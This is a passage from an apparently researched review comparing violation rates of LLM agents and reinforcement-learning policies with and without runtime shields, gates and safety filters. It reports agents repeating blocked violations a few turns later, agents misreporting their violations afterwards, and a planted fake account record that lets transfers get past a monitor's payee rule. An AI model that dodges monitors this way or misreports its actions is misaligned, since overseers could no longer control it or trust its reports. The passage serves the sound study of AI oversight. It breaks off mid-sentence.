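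An agent may also repeat a blocked violation a few turns later. A trial that checks only the next action will miss this displacement in time. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, followed agents long enough to measure it.

Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as whether a ticket authorises the agent to grant access. The same action is a violation in one version and legitimate in the other, so the pair reveals both over-blocking and missed violations. A detector predicts from the model's internal activity whether a proposed action is unauthorised. If it flags the action, the system makes the agent regenerate that turn.

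The researchers restored episodes to the point just before a violating call, then continued them both with and without the gate, using the same random seed. The violation rates without the gate are therefore much higher than in ordinary episodes, where the four models committed violations 2 to 13 percent of the time after reading the deciding fact.

Checking a single action seemed very effective at first. For Gemma-4, it cut violations at that turn from 41 to 5.5 percent, but 70 percent of the prevented violations occurred within the next six turns. The figure was 59 to 65 percent for Qwen3.8 and Muse, and 16 percent for gpt-oss. Checking every action worked much better for most models:

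| Agent | Episodes with a violation, no gate | Every action checked | Authorised tasks completed, no gate | Every action checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 68% | 15% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 5% | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| Muse | 38% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss | 77% | 63% | 94% | 92.5% |

The gate had the smallest effect on gpt-oss, the 20-billion-parameter model that also changed little under the checker of Sah and colleagues. The first check failed to prevent most of the model's violations. Few of those it did prevent came back later, so postponement does not explain the small effect.

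Repeated false alarms caused the loss of authorised work. In a second version, the system regenerated the turn at the first flag and sent every later flagged action to an approver. Gemma-4's violations fell from 70 to 9 percent, and it completed every authorised task. The approver was simulated and applied the scenario's own permission rule, so a human with incomplete information would probably do worse.

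The paired design also shows that, with every action checked, the gate led to a violation that would not otherwise have happened in 5 of about 400 unauthorised episodes, four of them with Muse, and removed a violation in 128. However, each task centres on one critical action, so the count of new violations may miss other kinds of harm. The gate also had the agent rewrite its first flagged action, and agents may react differently if the gate simply refuses the action.

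Fayyazi and colleagues also looked at what the agents said afterwards, which checks on tool calls don't cover. For Gemma-4, gpt-oss and Qwen3.8 together, the share of episodes in which the agent committed a violation and then misreported it fell from 9.6 to 1.1 percent when the system used the approver. Most of this drop came from preventing violations.

### What only a live run can show

Sah and colleagues could test a stricter limit on rejections by ending recorded episodes early, without running any agent again. They could not have used recordings to test a clearer refusal, or to discover that GPT-4o-mini would get stuck on one refusal and that most of Gemma-4's prevented violations would return.

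A live trial is informative only if the agents try to break the rules. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark to test their gates on, but none met all their conditions. The closest was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks. It has permissive tools and scores the final state, but its tasks rarely lead agents to break a rule. In a trial run with five gates, only one rule triggered. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, a gate that checked whether each call was valid never triggered in 200 tasks. Success was 52.5 percent without the gate and 51.0 percent with it, but the gate cannot have caused the difference.

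## Studies of recorded plans and action traces

Other studies apply a shield's rules to plans and actions that an agent has already produced. The violation counts before and after enforcement then come from the same record, but they don't capture how the agent would have responded to a blocked action.

### Plans for 200 security incidents

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) used 200 closed cases from a financial-sector security operations centre, the team that responds to attacks on an organisation's computers. Two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each case and proposed a response plan using five possible actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a computer, reset administrator credentials, block an outgoing network address, and restore a computer. Each model wrote one plan per case with the policy rules in its prompt and one without them, making 800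 plans in total.

Neither model could carry out an action. The violations in this study are therefore proposals that would break a rule if someone followed the plan as written. There were four rules:

- If the case data show a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker remote control, the plan must isolate the computer.
- Evidence collection must come before restoration.
- Restoring a computer requires approval.
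- Isolating a computer requires approval.

The checker is ordinary program code. It inserts missing steps under the first two rules and removes unapproved actions under the other two. If a plan contains only an unapproved restoration, the checker inserts evidence collection and then removes the restoration, so only evidence collection remains.

| Model and prompt | Plans with a violation | Actions removed | Proposed actions that analysts also took, before repair | The same, after repair |
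|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no rules in prompt | 36.0% | 73 | 82.7% | 94.5% |
| Claude, rules in prompt | 87.0% | 182 | 66.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT, no rules in prompt | 54.0% | 113 | 80.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT, rules in prompt | 47.0% | 98 | 81.1% | 97.3% |

After repair, the violation rate fell to about zero in all four conditions. This follows largely from the design, because the same checker repairs and evaluates the plans. A second pass over the repaired plans changed nothing.

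The checker removed 466 actions, 431 restorations and 35 isolations, all for violating one of the two approval rules. It recorded no violations of the other two rules. The first of these concerns the reverse-shell pattern, which appeared in no case, so the models had no opportunity to break it and the lack of violations is not evidence of compliance. The second requires evidence collection before restoration. The models had 431 opportunities to break this rule and put evidence collection first each time, which does indicate compliance.

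### Why agreement with the analysts rose

Barbieri and colleagues compared the plans with what human analysts had done in the same cases. By the checker's rules, the analysts committed no violations in the 200 cases, but the way their work was recorded and translated made violations almost impossible. Their records contain no restorations. The researchers also had no log of real approvals, so they translated the analysts' tasks into the five actions using a fixed table that treats the analysts' isolations as approved.

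The same arrangement probably explains why enforcement never removed a step that the analysts had taken. The analysts isolated a computer in 191 cases, and the models proposed isolation in all but 43 of their 764 plans for those cases. The checker kept these isolations and removed 35 others, exactly the number that the models had proposed in cases where the analysts isolated nothing. It therefore seems to have counted an isolation as approved if the analysts had carried it out. If so, it could remove only steps that the analysts had not taken, and agreement with the analysts was bound to rise.

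Some of the removed actions might have been acceptable to a supervisor. Barbieri and colleagues also tried keeping all 466 in the plans and marking them for human approval. These plans covered just as many of the analysts' steps but contained more actions that the analysts had not taken.

Enforcement did not correct a larger disagreement between the analysts and the models. The analysts reset administrator credentials in 191 cases, but the models omitted this step from 515 of the 764 matching plans. No rule required a reset, so the checker did not insert one.

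### The same policy text, opposite effects

Putting the rules in the prompt raised the number of Claude's plans with a violation from 72 to 174 out of 200 and lowered GPT's from 108 to 94. Both changes are statistically significant, but Barbieri and colleagues consider GPT's too small to matter in practice. In three reruns of the whole set, the number of removed restorations stayed between 422 and 435.

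The researchers did not investigate why the models reacted differently. Restoration appears in two of the text's rules, which may have led Claude to include it in its plans. The list of actions also had no entry for requesting approval, so a model that meant "restore this computer once a supervisor agrees" could only propose the restoration. Some of Claude's apparent violations may therefore be requests for approval that the format could not express. A test with a "request approval" action would help settle this.

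### Temporal rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed existing traces through MonPoly, a program that checks records against rules in temporal logic. Their five general rules require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device or setting. The rule for deletions, for example, is

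$$\Box\,\forall a.\ \big(\text{destructive}(a)\rightarrow\blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\big),$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier point".

The study applied the rules to GPT-4o's runs on AgentDojo and to STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks, each a sequence of tool calls that look harmless individually until the last one does the damage.

| Traces | Flagged | Total | Share |
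|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, final harmful steps | 347 | 483 | 71.8% |

Three other monitors flagged the same number of STAC attacks, so the software probably applied the rules correctly. Although the rules are temporal, they flagged every action of a risky type in AgentDojo because none of its traces contains an approval. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, they flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of benign runs.

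AgentDojo's format partly explains these false alarms, because the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. Kekatos and colleagues studied 1,980 traces from $\tau$-bench, where the user can reply throughout, and found that in 52.5 percent of them the user gave permission before the agent made a change. A gate that can see such approvals should raise fewer false alarms than the AgentDojo figure suggests.

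A more specific rule flags a transfer only if the payee does not already appear as a sender or recipient in the account data. Compared with the general rule on moving money, it reduced alarms on 25 benign banking runs from 11 to 6, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent.

An attacker can defeat this rule by planting the payee's details in text that looks like an account record. One such line made 94 percent of 403 flagged transfers pass. The researchers then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the details came from a lookup the agent itself had requested. This stopped the attack without changing the detections or false alarms on the original traces.

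### Violations that depend on hidden facts

An action can also break a rule because of a fact that neither the agent nor the user sees. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is a staffing document that only managers and human resources may see. Neither its name nor the folder listing indicates this restriction, so the agent shares all three files.

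Wu and Gong gave five models 60 risky tasks of this kind and 60 safe ones. The prompt told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. The models committed violations in 286 of the 300 risky runs. When the prompt also stated the company's general rules, the number fell to 122, even though the models still could not see which files or people the rules applied to. Violations remained in 25 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's risky runs and 85 percent of GPT-5.4 nano's.

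A shield that sees only the same material has the same difficulty. Human reviewers found 304 violations in the 600 runs whose prompts omitted the rules, including 18 in tasks designed to be safe. A simple filter that searched the visible content for sensitive words and figures detected 122 of the 304 violations (40 percent). It mostly missed violations that depended on hidden facts, such as a contact having left the company. If a gate used this filter, violations of that type would make up a larger share of the total after enforcement than before.

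Wu and Gong's own checker, Sentinel, has a database of the hidden facts. It checks what the company's records would look like after the proposed action. For example, it can stop an email to an outside partner because the agent read a confidential report earlier in the session. Sentinel detected 267 of the 304 violations and raised five false alarms. In ten of the 37 cases it missed, it asked for clarification instead of blocking the action, and the request might have prevented some of those violations in practice.

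This result depends on a complete database, and the same researchers wrote both the tasks and the checks. In a separate simulation on the designed cases, Sentinel detected every violation when it had all the facts. Detection fell to 52 percent on average when the researchers deleted a random half of the people and documents from the database. A shield may therefore miss violations of a rule it covers when its data are incomplete.

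### Required steps never taken

In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined omissions by coding agents. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login. The feature worked, but the agent never added a check to reject expired sessions, so a session remained usable after it should have ended.

Feng and colleagues analysed runs in which the agents' code passed its functional tests. The language model GPT-5.6-Sol read each run that failed the safety tests and judged whether the failure involved a forbidden action, an omitted duty or both. The first three rows of the table give the results as shares of all the runs analysed. The last row follows from them, assuming that the model gave every unsafe run at least one label.

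| Share of runs | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe for any reason | 75.8% | 80.8% |
| With a forbidden action | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| With an omitted duty | 45.6% | 56.9% |
| With a forbidden action only | 30.2% | 23.9% |

A perfect gate that blocked every forbidden action and changed nothing else would make only the runs in the last row safe. The share of unsafe runs would fall from 80.8 to 56.9 percent for GLM-5.3 and from 75.8 to 45.6 percent for DeepSeek. Omitted duties played a part in 70 percent of GLM-5.3's unsafe runs without the gate and would account for all the unsafe runs that remained with it.

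The exact shares are uncertain because the boundary between the two categories is a matter of judgement and a single language model assigned all the labels. For instance, someone could describe the login example as omitting an expiry check or as writing insecure code.

Existing safety models rarely detect omitted duties. Feng and colleagues tested three of them on 120 real runs in which human experts had confirmed 339 omissions. The best of the three found 5.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, found 49.0 percent, and a model that the researchers trained for this task found 57.5 percent. Detection became harder when many actions followed the event that created the duty, or when several duties were outstanding at once.

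In a live test on 186 coding tasks, the researchers showed an agent the trained model's list of missing steps when the agent first tried to finish. The share of tasks whose code passed both functional and safety tests rose from 6.5 to 15.1 percent. Only asking the agent to recheck its work for safety problems raised the share to 8.1 percent.

### Sequences in which every step passes

A series of actions can break a rule even though each action passes its own check. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe four ways this can happen, using examples from insurance and purchasing:

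- **Threshold laundering:** An insurer must refer accounts with more than $250,000 in recent losses to a manager. The check sees $210,000 and passes the account. A later document adds $75,000, but no one repeats the check.
- **Cumulative sum violation:** An agent makes three purchases of $90. Each is below the limit of $100 per purchase, but together they exceed the daily limit of $250.
- **Authority creep:** An application has four irregularities, and three are enough to require a senior reviewer. Successive steps resolve or dismiss three of them, each for a defensible reason, and the application no longer qualifies for review.
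- **Context collapse:** A reviewer approves a summary that has lost four of the five facts that mattered. Each summary along the way was faithful to the one before it.

Each type of violation needs a different fix. The insurer can repeat its loss check just before issuing a quote, and the purchasing system can keep a running total. For the other two, someone has to recount the irregularities from the original evidence or compare the decision with the original application. Checks that cover one step at a time therefore miss these violations, but a gate that keeps a record of earlier steps may catch them.

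Kurady and colleagues do not measure how common such violations are. The nearest measurement is in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared several checkers on 72 recorded runs with a violation and 80 without one. Many of the violations depended on the order of actions or on whether the agent had validated a particular file before using it. VIGIL checks the whole trace so far, whereas AgentSpec and a second system, Progent, judge each action as the agent proposes it.

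| Checker | Violating runs detected, of 72 | Compliant runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |

The two action-level checkers missed 53 and 44 percent of the violating runs. Some of these misses may result from how the researchers translated the rules into each system's format, so the figures do not measure compositional violations alone. The miss rates also depend heavily on which runs are tested. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec detected 290 of 300 violating runs and VIGIL detected 298.

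VIGIL checks the whole trace but still misses some violations. In one run, an agent called a script that created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. The rules required an integrity check between these steps, but both happened inside the script, so the trace recorded only one call.

### What replay can establish

Replay lets researchers identify exactly which rule caused each result. Barbieri and colleagues can trace each of their 466 removals to one rule and one plan. Researchers can also change a rule and retest it on the same traces. When Kekatos and colleagues applied the payee rule to 700 benign banking runs from many models, the rule removed 75 alarms and added none. The runs were identical, so the rule change fully explains the difference.

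These studies leave unknown how an agent would react to a block. Wu and Gong's checker made the same decision on each of 2,975 tool calls whether it ran after the fact or in a simulation of live checking, but the simulation kept the sequence of calls fixed. The rules of Kekatos and colleagues raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, so the steps recorded after that alarm cannot be used to predict a run with a live gate.

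The incident-response study avoids part of this problem because the models had finished their plans before the checker changed anything. It leaves open how the changes affect the people who read the plans. An analyst may seek approval for a proposed restoration, but may never consider it if they see only the repaired plan.

Nobody appears to have published violation counts from before and after a shield was added to a system in service. Barbieri and colleagues used real incidents, but the cases had closed and nobody acted on the models' plans. Li and colleagues tested instruction bundles for agents distributed by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. In 216 runs, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them as violations. In one case, the instructions told the agent to stop if a command-line tool was out of date. The version check did not return an acceptable result,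 but the agent continued with the deployment. All the runs took place in a sandbox with dummy versions of the external tools, and the researchers only recorded which calls VIGIL would have blocked.

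## Comparisons of several policies under the same shield

The most direct way to test whether violations without a shield predict violations with it is to run several policies with and without the same shield and compare their rankings. The experiments described so far give mixed hints. The two trained Pac-Man players ranked in the same order with and without the supervisor, while two versions of a robot-arm policy with similar violation rates unfiltered had very different rates under the same filter.

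A policy's violation rate before enforcement might also predict how often the shield intervenes, how much performance the policy loses, and how many violations follow if the shield fails. Each outcome needs its own test, because the rate can predict one well and another badly.

A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

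where $n$ is the number of policies and $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s rank without the shield and its rank with it. The value is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. With few policies, a high value can easily arise by chance. Two random rankings of three policies match exactly one time in six.

### Shields that leave no violations to compare

In two-player Snake, a player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained four policies with a reward that encouraged them to cut the opponent off, which takes them close to the other snake. At each crossing, the shield estimates the collision risk of every corridor over the next 15 steps and blocks those whose risk exceeds a set limit.

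One policy trained without a shield and one with a shield that only blocked. The other two trained with what the researchers call an informed shield, which also subtracts 100 points for each action it blocks. All four then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the same shield, set to a limit of 1 percent:

| Training | Games won without the shield | Games won with the shield |
|---|---|---|
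| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that only blocks, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

The best and worst policies were 172 wins apart without the shield and 19 apart with it, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.2, but this is hard to interpret because the ranking with the shield may be mostly noise.

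Shielded policies lost only when the opponent finished its apples first, never through a collision. The observed residual violation rate was therefore zero for all four policies. With no violations in 1,000 games per policy, each true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, so one policy could be more likely than another to commit a violation despite the shield.

Brorholt and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tested their shield for the bouncing ball. A trained agent may act safely most of the time and seldom need the shield to intervene, so they used an agent that acted at random and ran it for a million episodes. The shield built from the coarsest grid and the fewest simulated samples allowed an unsafe run, while the finer shields allowed none. A policy that usually acted safely might never have reached the states where the coarse shield was wrong.

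### Residual violations in a diabetes simulator

A shield that often fails gives a better test. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) applied one to policies that recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated patients. They trained the policies with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. They trained each policy on a single patient, then tested it on nine others with different metabolisms for seven simulated days.

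The shield pairs each of the policy's highest-rated doses with every possible meal size and predicts the patient's glucose level for each combination. If the predicted level is below 80 milligrams per decilitre or above an upper threshold, the shield makes that action less likely but still possible. If glucose is already below 60, it blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates. Between 60 and 80, it does not change the policy's actions, because small prediction errors in that range had led to repeated unnecessary corrections.

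The target range for glucose is 70 to 180, so time outside that range serves as a violation rate. The table gives it as a percentage for patients who use an insulin pump:

| Algorithm | Type 1, no shield | Type 1, shield | Type 2, no shield | Type 2, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 19.2 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 5.0 |
| FOCOPS | 20.4 | 17.4 | 26.8 | 23.4 |
| RCPO | 20.5 | 13.6 | 28.5 | 15.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 22.5 | 14.4 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
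| TRPO-Lag | 23.1 | 17.3 | 22.8 | 18.6 |
| CRPO | 24.1 | 16.2 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| CUP | 26.5 | 26.7 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| PCPO | 64.7 | 64.9 | 58.4 | 56.4 |

The rank correlation between the shielded and unshielded figures is 0.62 for type 1, 0.86 for type 2, and 0.62 for a third group, type 2 patients without a pump. PCPO raises all three correlations because it is far worse than the other algorithms in every column. Without it, they fall to 0.43, 0.79 and 0.43. With only seven algorithms, a correlation of 0.43 could easily arise by chance. The averages are also noisy. For example, RCPO's shielded figure for type 2 has a standard deviation of more than 10 percentage points.

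The violation rate before enforcement identified the one very bad policy and roughly ranked the rest, but it did not predict how much the shield would help each one. Without the shield, RCPO and FOCOPS spent almost the same amount of time outside the range on type 1 patients. The shield cut that time by a third for RCPO but by only 15 percent for FOCOPS.

For type 2 patients with a pump, the shield helped good policies more than bad ones. It removed 73 percent of CPO's time outside the range and 3 percent of PCPO's. By contrast, the supervisor in Pac-Man removed a larger share of violations from the player that committed more. Kwon and colleagues explain that their shield can only adjust the probabilities that the policy supplies, so it can do little when the policy proposes no good actions. For CUP and PCPO, a cruder shield that overrides the policy with fixed rules sometimes did better,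 although it often made the other policies worse.

Time in range also does not reflect some changes in behaviour. For type 2 patients without a pump, the shield increased PPO-Lag's time in range by 4.5 percentage points but made glucose levels more variable, which Kwon and colleagues treat as a separate clinical risk.

The study also compares unshielded violation rates on the training patient and on new patients. Excluding PCPO, time outside the range rose from 11–17 percent on the training patient to 22–26 percent on new patients. The algorithms' ranking hardly changed. Rates from the training environment may therefore be good enough to rank policies, but they would have badly underestimated the violations the shield had to handle.

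### Two learning algorithms under one filter

The other useful comparison of residual violations comes from Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*. They applied safety filters based on control barrier functions to simulated carts, quadrotors and walking robots. For each task, they trained five policies with the algorithm SAC and five with PPO, all shielded in training, and later ran them with the filter on and off. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which a policy broke a limit that the filter covers:

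| Task | SAC, no filter | SAC, filter | PPO, no filter | PPO, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | 29.5 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.1 |
| Cart and pole, following a path | 15.3 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 0.2 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, following a path | 2.1 | 0.4 | 37.0 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, hovering | 0.1 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 3.1 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

In all five tasks, the PPO policies committed more violations both with and without the filter. The two cart results are weak evidence because, with the filter on, the groups differ by only one or two episodes in about 1,000. The differences in the three quadrotor tasks are large enough to be meaningful, and together they are the clearest sign that policies with more violations before enforcement also have more afterwards. In a sixth task, hovering in a plane, neither group broke a covered limit with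 or without the filter.

As in Pac-Man, the policies' unsafe-episode rates without the filter predicted their order with it, but not their filtered rates. Filtering removed more than 99 percent of the PPO policies' unsafe episodes in the cart path-following task, but only about a third in the 3D quadrotor path-following task. Each task has its own filter, so these percentages do not compare policies under one shield, but they do show that no single factor converts unfiltered rates to filtered ones.

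### Why one safety margin does not fit every policy

Kushwaha and Biron also investigated why a filter can work for one policy and fail for another. Their filter uses a Koopman model, which describes the system by a longer list of quantities $z$, including nonlinear functions of the original state. With a good list, a linear rule predicts the next values well even if the system itself is not linear. For a command $u$, the filter requires

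$$h(Az_t+Bu_t)\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(z_t)+\rho_m,$$

where $h$ is the barrier function, $\eta$ sets how fast the system may approach the limit, and $\rho_m$ is a margin for errors in the prediction.

The usual way to set the margin is to collect data with an existing policy and choose a value that covers 95 percent of the prediction errors. On new data from the same policy, the margin still covered about 95 percent. On other trained policies, it covered as little as 3 percent for the quadrotors and 0.2 percent for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

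The cause was that the policy used to collect the data added very little random variation to its commands, so the same situation nearly always came with the same command. The fitting procedure could not separate the effect of the motors from that of the situation, and on the 3D quadrotor it even gave the effect of one motor the wrong sign. The predictions were accurate when the drone flew as it had under the collecting policy, but wrong when another policy used the motors differently.

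Widening the margin did not solve the problem, because the other policies needed margins 5 to 13 times wider, which the motors were often too weak to satisfy. Collecting the data again with much larger random variation raised median coverage to between 88 and 96 percent on the quadrotors, but coverage remained at 64 percent for the walking robot and 53 percent for HalfCheetah.

Across the trained policies, the rank correlation between coverage and the distance of a policy's actions from those of the collecting policy was −0.90 for one quadrotor task and −0.80 for another. This is the only correlation across policies reported in these studies, and it concerns errors in the filter's model. A policy's violation rate before enforcement would not show this distance, because a policy might break few limits while using the motors in an unfamiliar way, or many while using them in the familiar way.

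Poor coverage doesn't always lead to violations, however. Kushwaha and Biron prove that a prediction error beyond the margin matters only when the command leaves little room before a limit. Their SAC policies were that close to a covered limit in at most 3 percent of steps on the quadrotors, compared with 69 percent for the walking robot and 99 percent for HalfCheetah. The share of time that a policy spends close to a limit may therefore predict residual violations better than its past violations do. This share can differ greatly between two policies with no violations, and an experimenter can measure it without waiting for a failure.

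### Norms outside the filter

For the 3D quadrotor, the shield covered only some of the norms. The filter covered altitude and, in one task, some limits on turning, but other limits on speed, angle and rate of turn had no barrier.

The SAC policies shielded during training never broke a covered limit in their evaluation, but they broke at least one limit in 6.3 percent of steps when hovering and 12.6 percent when following a path. Policies trained by the same algorithm without any filter broke at least one limit in 7.0 and 12.2 percent of steps, respectively. The comparison is indirect because the policies differ, but it provides no evidence that the filter reduced violations of the limits it did not cover.

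Kushwaha and Biron removed these violations by penalizing the policies during training for breaking any limit, which brought both figures to 0.0 percent. The policies' return, the total reward per episode, fell from 223 to 219 for hovering and from 213 to 204 for the path.

### Predicting interventions

Interventions are easier to predict. In the SOCpilot study of incident-response plans, the number of actions removed from each model's plans was another count of its violations. For live control, the best data come from *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance...* (2022), where "run-time assurance" is the aerospace term for a safety filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations, and ran every final policy 100 times with the filter on and off.

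Most of the agents had to dock one spacecraft with another. The craft starts 100 to 150 metres away and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. On the way it must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer and is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

The researchers compared filters that switch to a backup controller at the last moment with filters that make the smallest possible correction. The table shows agents trained with PPO for docking in two dimensions. "Violating" is the percentage of steps above a limit without the filter, and "corrected" is the percentage of steps that the filter changed when it was on:

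| Training | Switching filter: violating | Switching filter: corrected | Smallest correction: violating | Smallest correction: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 50.6 | 59.6 | 43.8 | 64.5 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 17.0 |
| Filter, no penalty | 67.3 | 69.4 | 92.3 | 88.0 |
| Filter, penalty for corrections | 0.18 | 0.15 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| Filter, corrected action stored | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |

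The percentages are the average counts divided by the average episode length. For each filter, the five kinds of training rank in the same order with and without it. Hamilton and colleagues tested four filters in two and three dimensions, which gives eight such comparisons for PPO. The order is the same in four of them and similar in three. In the eighth, the filter corrected practically every step for every policy, so there was no order to predict.

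This agreement is much stronger than the diabetes study shows for residual violations, probably because a policy that commands too high a speed without the filter still does so with it on, and the filter corrects it each time. The relation was weaker for agents trained with SAC. In one two-dimensional test, four kinds of training led to violations in 42 to 67 percent of steps, but the filter corrected all four in 26 to 29 percent of steps.

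The choice of filter still has a large effect on how often steps are corrected. Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations almost always stayed within the limits. The switching filter corrected 0.14 percent of their steps, while the smallest-correction filter corrected 17 percent because it starts acting before the craft reaches the limit.

Violations per episode also depend on how long episodes last. Without the switching filter, agents in the last row of the table committed only 18 violations per episode because their episodes ended after about 18 steps. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty committed 132. With the filter on, the last-row agents needed 371 corrections, the most of any group. A prediction based on violations per episode would have ranked them near the middle for corrections.

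Hamilton and colleagues studied 880 agents but do not report how many violations remained with the filter on.

### Predicting lost performance

How much a shield lowers a policy's performance depends largely on whether the policy earns its reward by breaking the norm. The hungry Pac-Man player lost about a quarter of its score because it had been earning points by eating ghosts. In Snake, a collision loses the game, so the shield improved every policy. Policies with fewer wins without the shield necessarily gained more from it, because all four reached nearly the same level with it.

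Kushwaha and Biron's walking robots show the first pattern more clearly. The norm is a speed limit, but running faster earns more reward. The researchers added a filter to policies trained without one and adjusted its margin until the policy passed a safety test. They tried margins from the largest down, running 300 new episodes for each. A margin passed if at most 8 episodes were unsafe, which supports a true risk of no more than 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

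Ten policies trained only for reward broke the speed limit in about 90% of steps. With the filter, all ten passed the test, but their average return fell from 7,267 to 543. Policies trained with a fixed penalty for violations had almost none before filtering, and their return fell only from 2,720 to 2,337. A third group, trained with an automatically adjusted penalty, also had very few violations, but its return fell from 2,760 to 1,335. The violation rate before enforcement therefore predicted the first group's very large loss, but not the difference between the two groups trained with penalties.

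Of the 120 policies in this test, 78 passed without a filter and 114 passed with one. On the carts and quadrotors, the filter barely reduced return. Because the margin varied from policy to policy, the test shows that most policies have some filter setting that works for them, but not how the policies would compare under a single setting.

A badly matched filter can also ruin a policy that rarely breaks the norm. In Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking task, agents trained with a penalty for violations but no filter exceeded a limit in 0.17 percent of steps and docked in 80 percent of runs. With the filter that corrected nearly every step, they docked in only 3 percent. Over-blocking caused this drop, so no violation rate could have predicted it.

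The stage at which the shield is introduced matters too. In the cruise-control task of Brorholt and colleagues, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The cost, which measures how badly the car does this, averaged 6,912 for a policy shielded in training and 11,371 for one shielded after training. Brorholt and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing how the shield picks a substitute when several actions are safe:

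| Choice of substitute | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| The policy's own preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |

The best rule lowered the cost by about 5 percent, while shielding during training lowered it by 39 percent. Following the policy's own preference was slightly worse than choosing at random on both measures. The policy was trained without the shield, so its preferences probably reflected plans that the shield blocked before they were complete.

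Training with a filter can keep a policy from learning its task. In Kushwaha and Biron's cart tasks, 4 of 10 policies never learned to balance the pole. In one of those runs, the filter replaced more than half of the possible commands with the same safe command, so those commands all had the same effect and training could not favor one over another. Adding a small penalty for each correction made some commands score better than others, and all four runs then succeeded.

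### If the shield fails

If someone switches off the whole shield before a run and conditions stay the same, the policy's expected violation rate is, by definition, its rate before enforcement. An operator who has only seen the policy with its shield on does not know this rate, and good results with the shield are a poor substitute for it.

In the Snake experiment, the policy trained with a blocking shield won 906 games with the shield and 698 without it. The policy trained without a shield won 913 with one and 870 without. The shielded learner had never experienced the consequences of a bad move, so it had no reason to avoid one. The 100-point penalty in the informed shields reduced this difference but did not remove it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early to teach the policy well, since it applied to moves that might lead to a collision some steps later and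 not to the collision itself. Only one policy of each kind was trained, so some of the difference between the shielded learners may be luck.

Hamilton and colleagues ran a larger test for such dependence and concluded that it sometimes arises, and that the random seed partly determines whether it does. One group of PPO agents, trained with a smallest-correction filter and no penalty for violations, docked in 96 percent of runs with the filter and 23 percent without it. Another group, trained without a filter but with the penalty, docked in 68 percent of runs with the filter and 69 percent without it. A comparison made only with the filter on would therefore favor the first group.

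Penalising corrections during training often reduced dependence on the filter, but the result varied with the filter used. In the table of docking agents above, agents trained this way with the switching filter broke a limit in 0.18 percent of steps when it was removed, compared with 39 percent for those trained with the smallest-correction filter. Kushwaha and Biron's SAC policies, also trained with a correction penalty, were unsafe in at most 2.1 percent of quadrotor episodes and 15 to 30 percent of cart episodes when the filter was off.

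An agent that goes on learning can also be weaned off its shield. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried this in six small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The shield keeps track of every state the agent could be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In two of the four conditions, the researchers removed the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either at once or by applying it with a gradually falling probability. The counts are averages over the six tasks:

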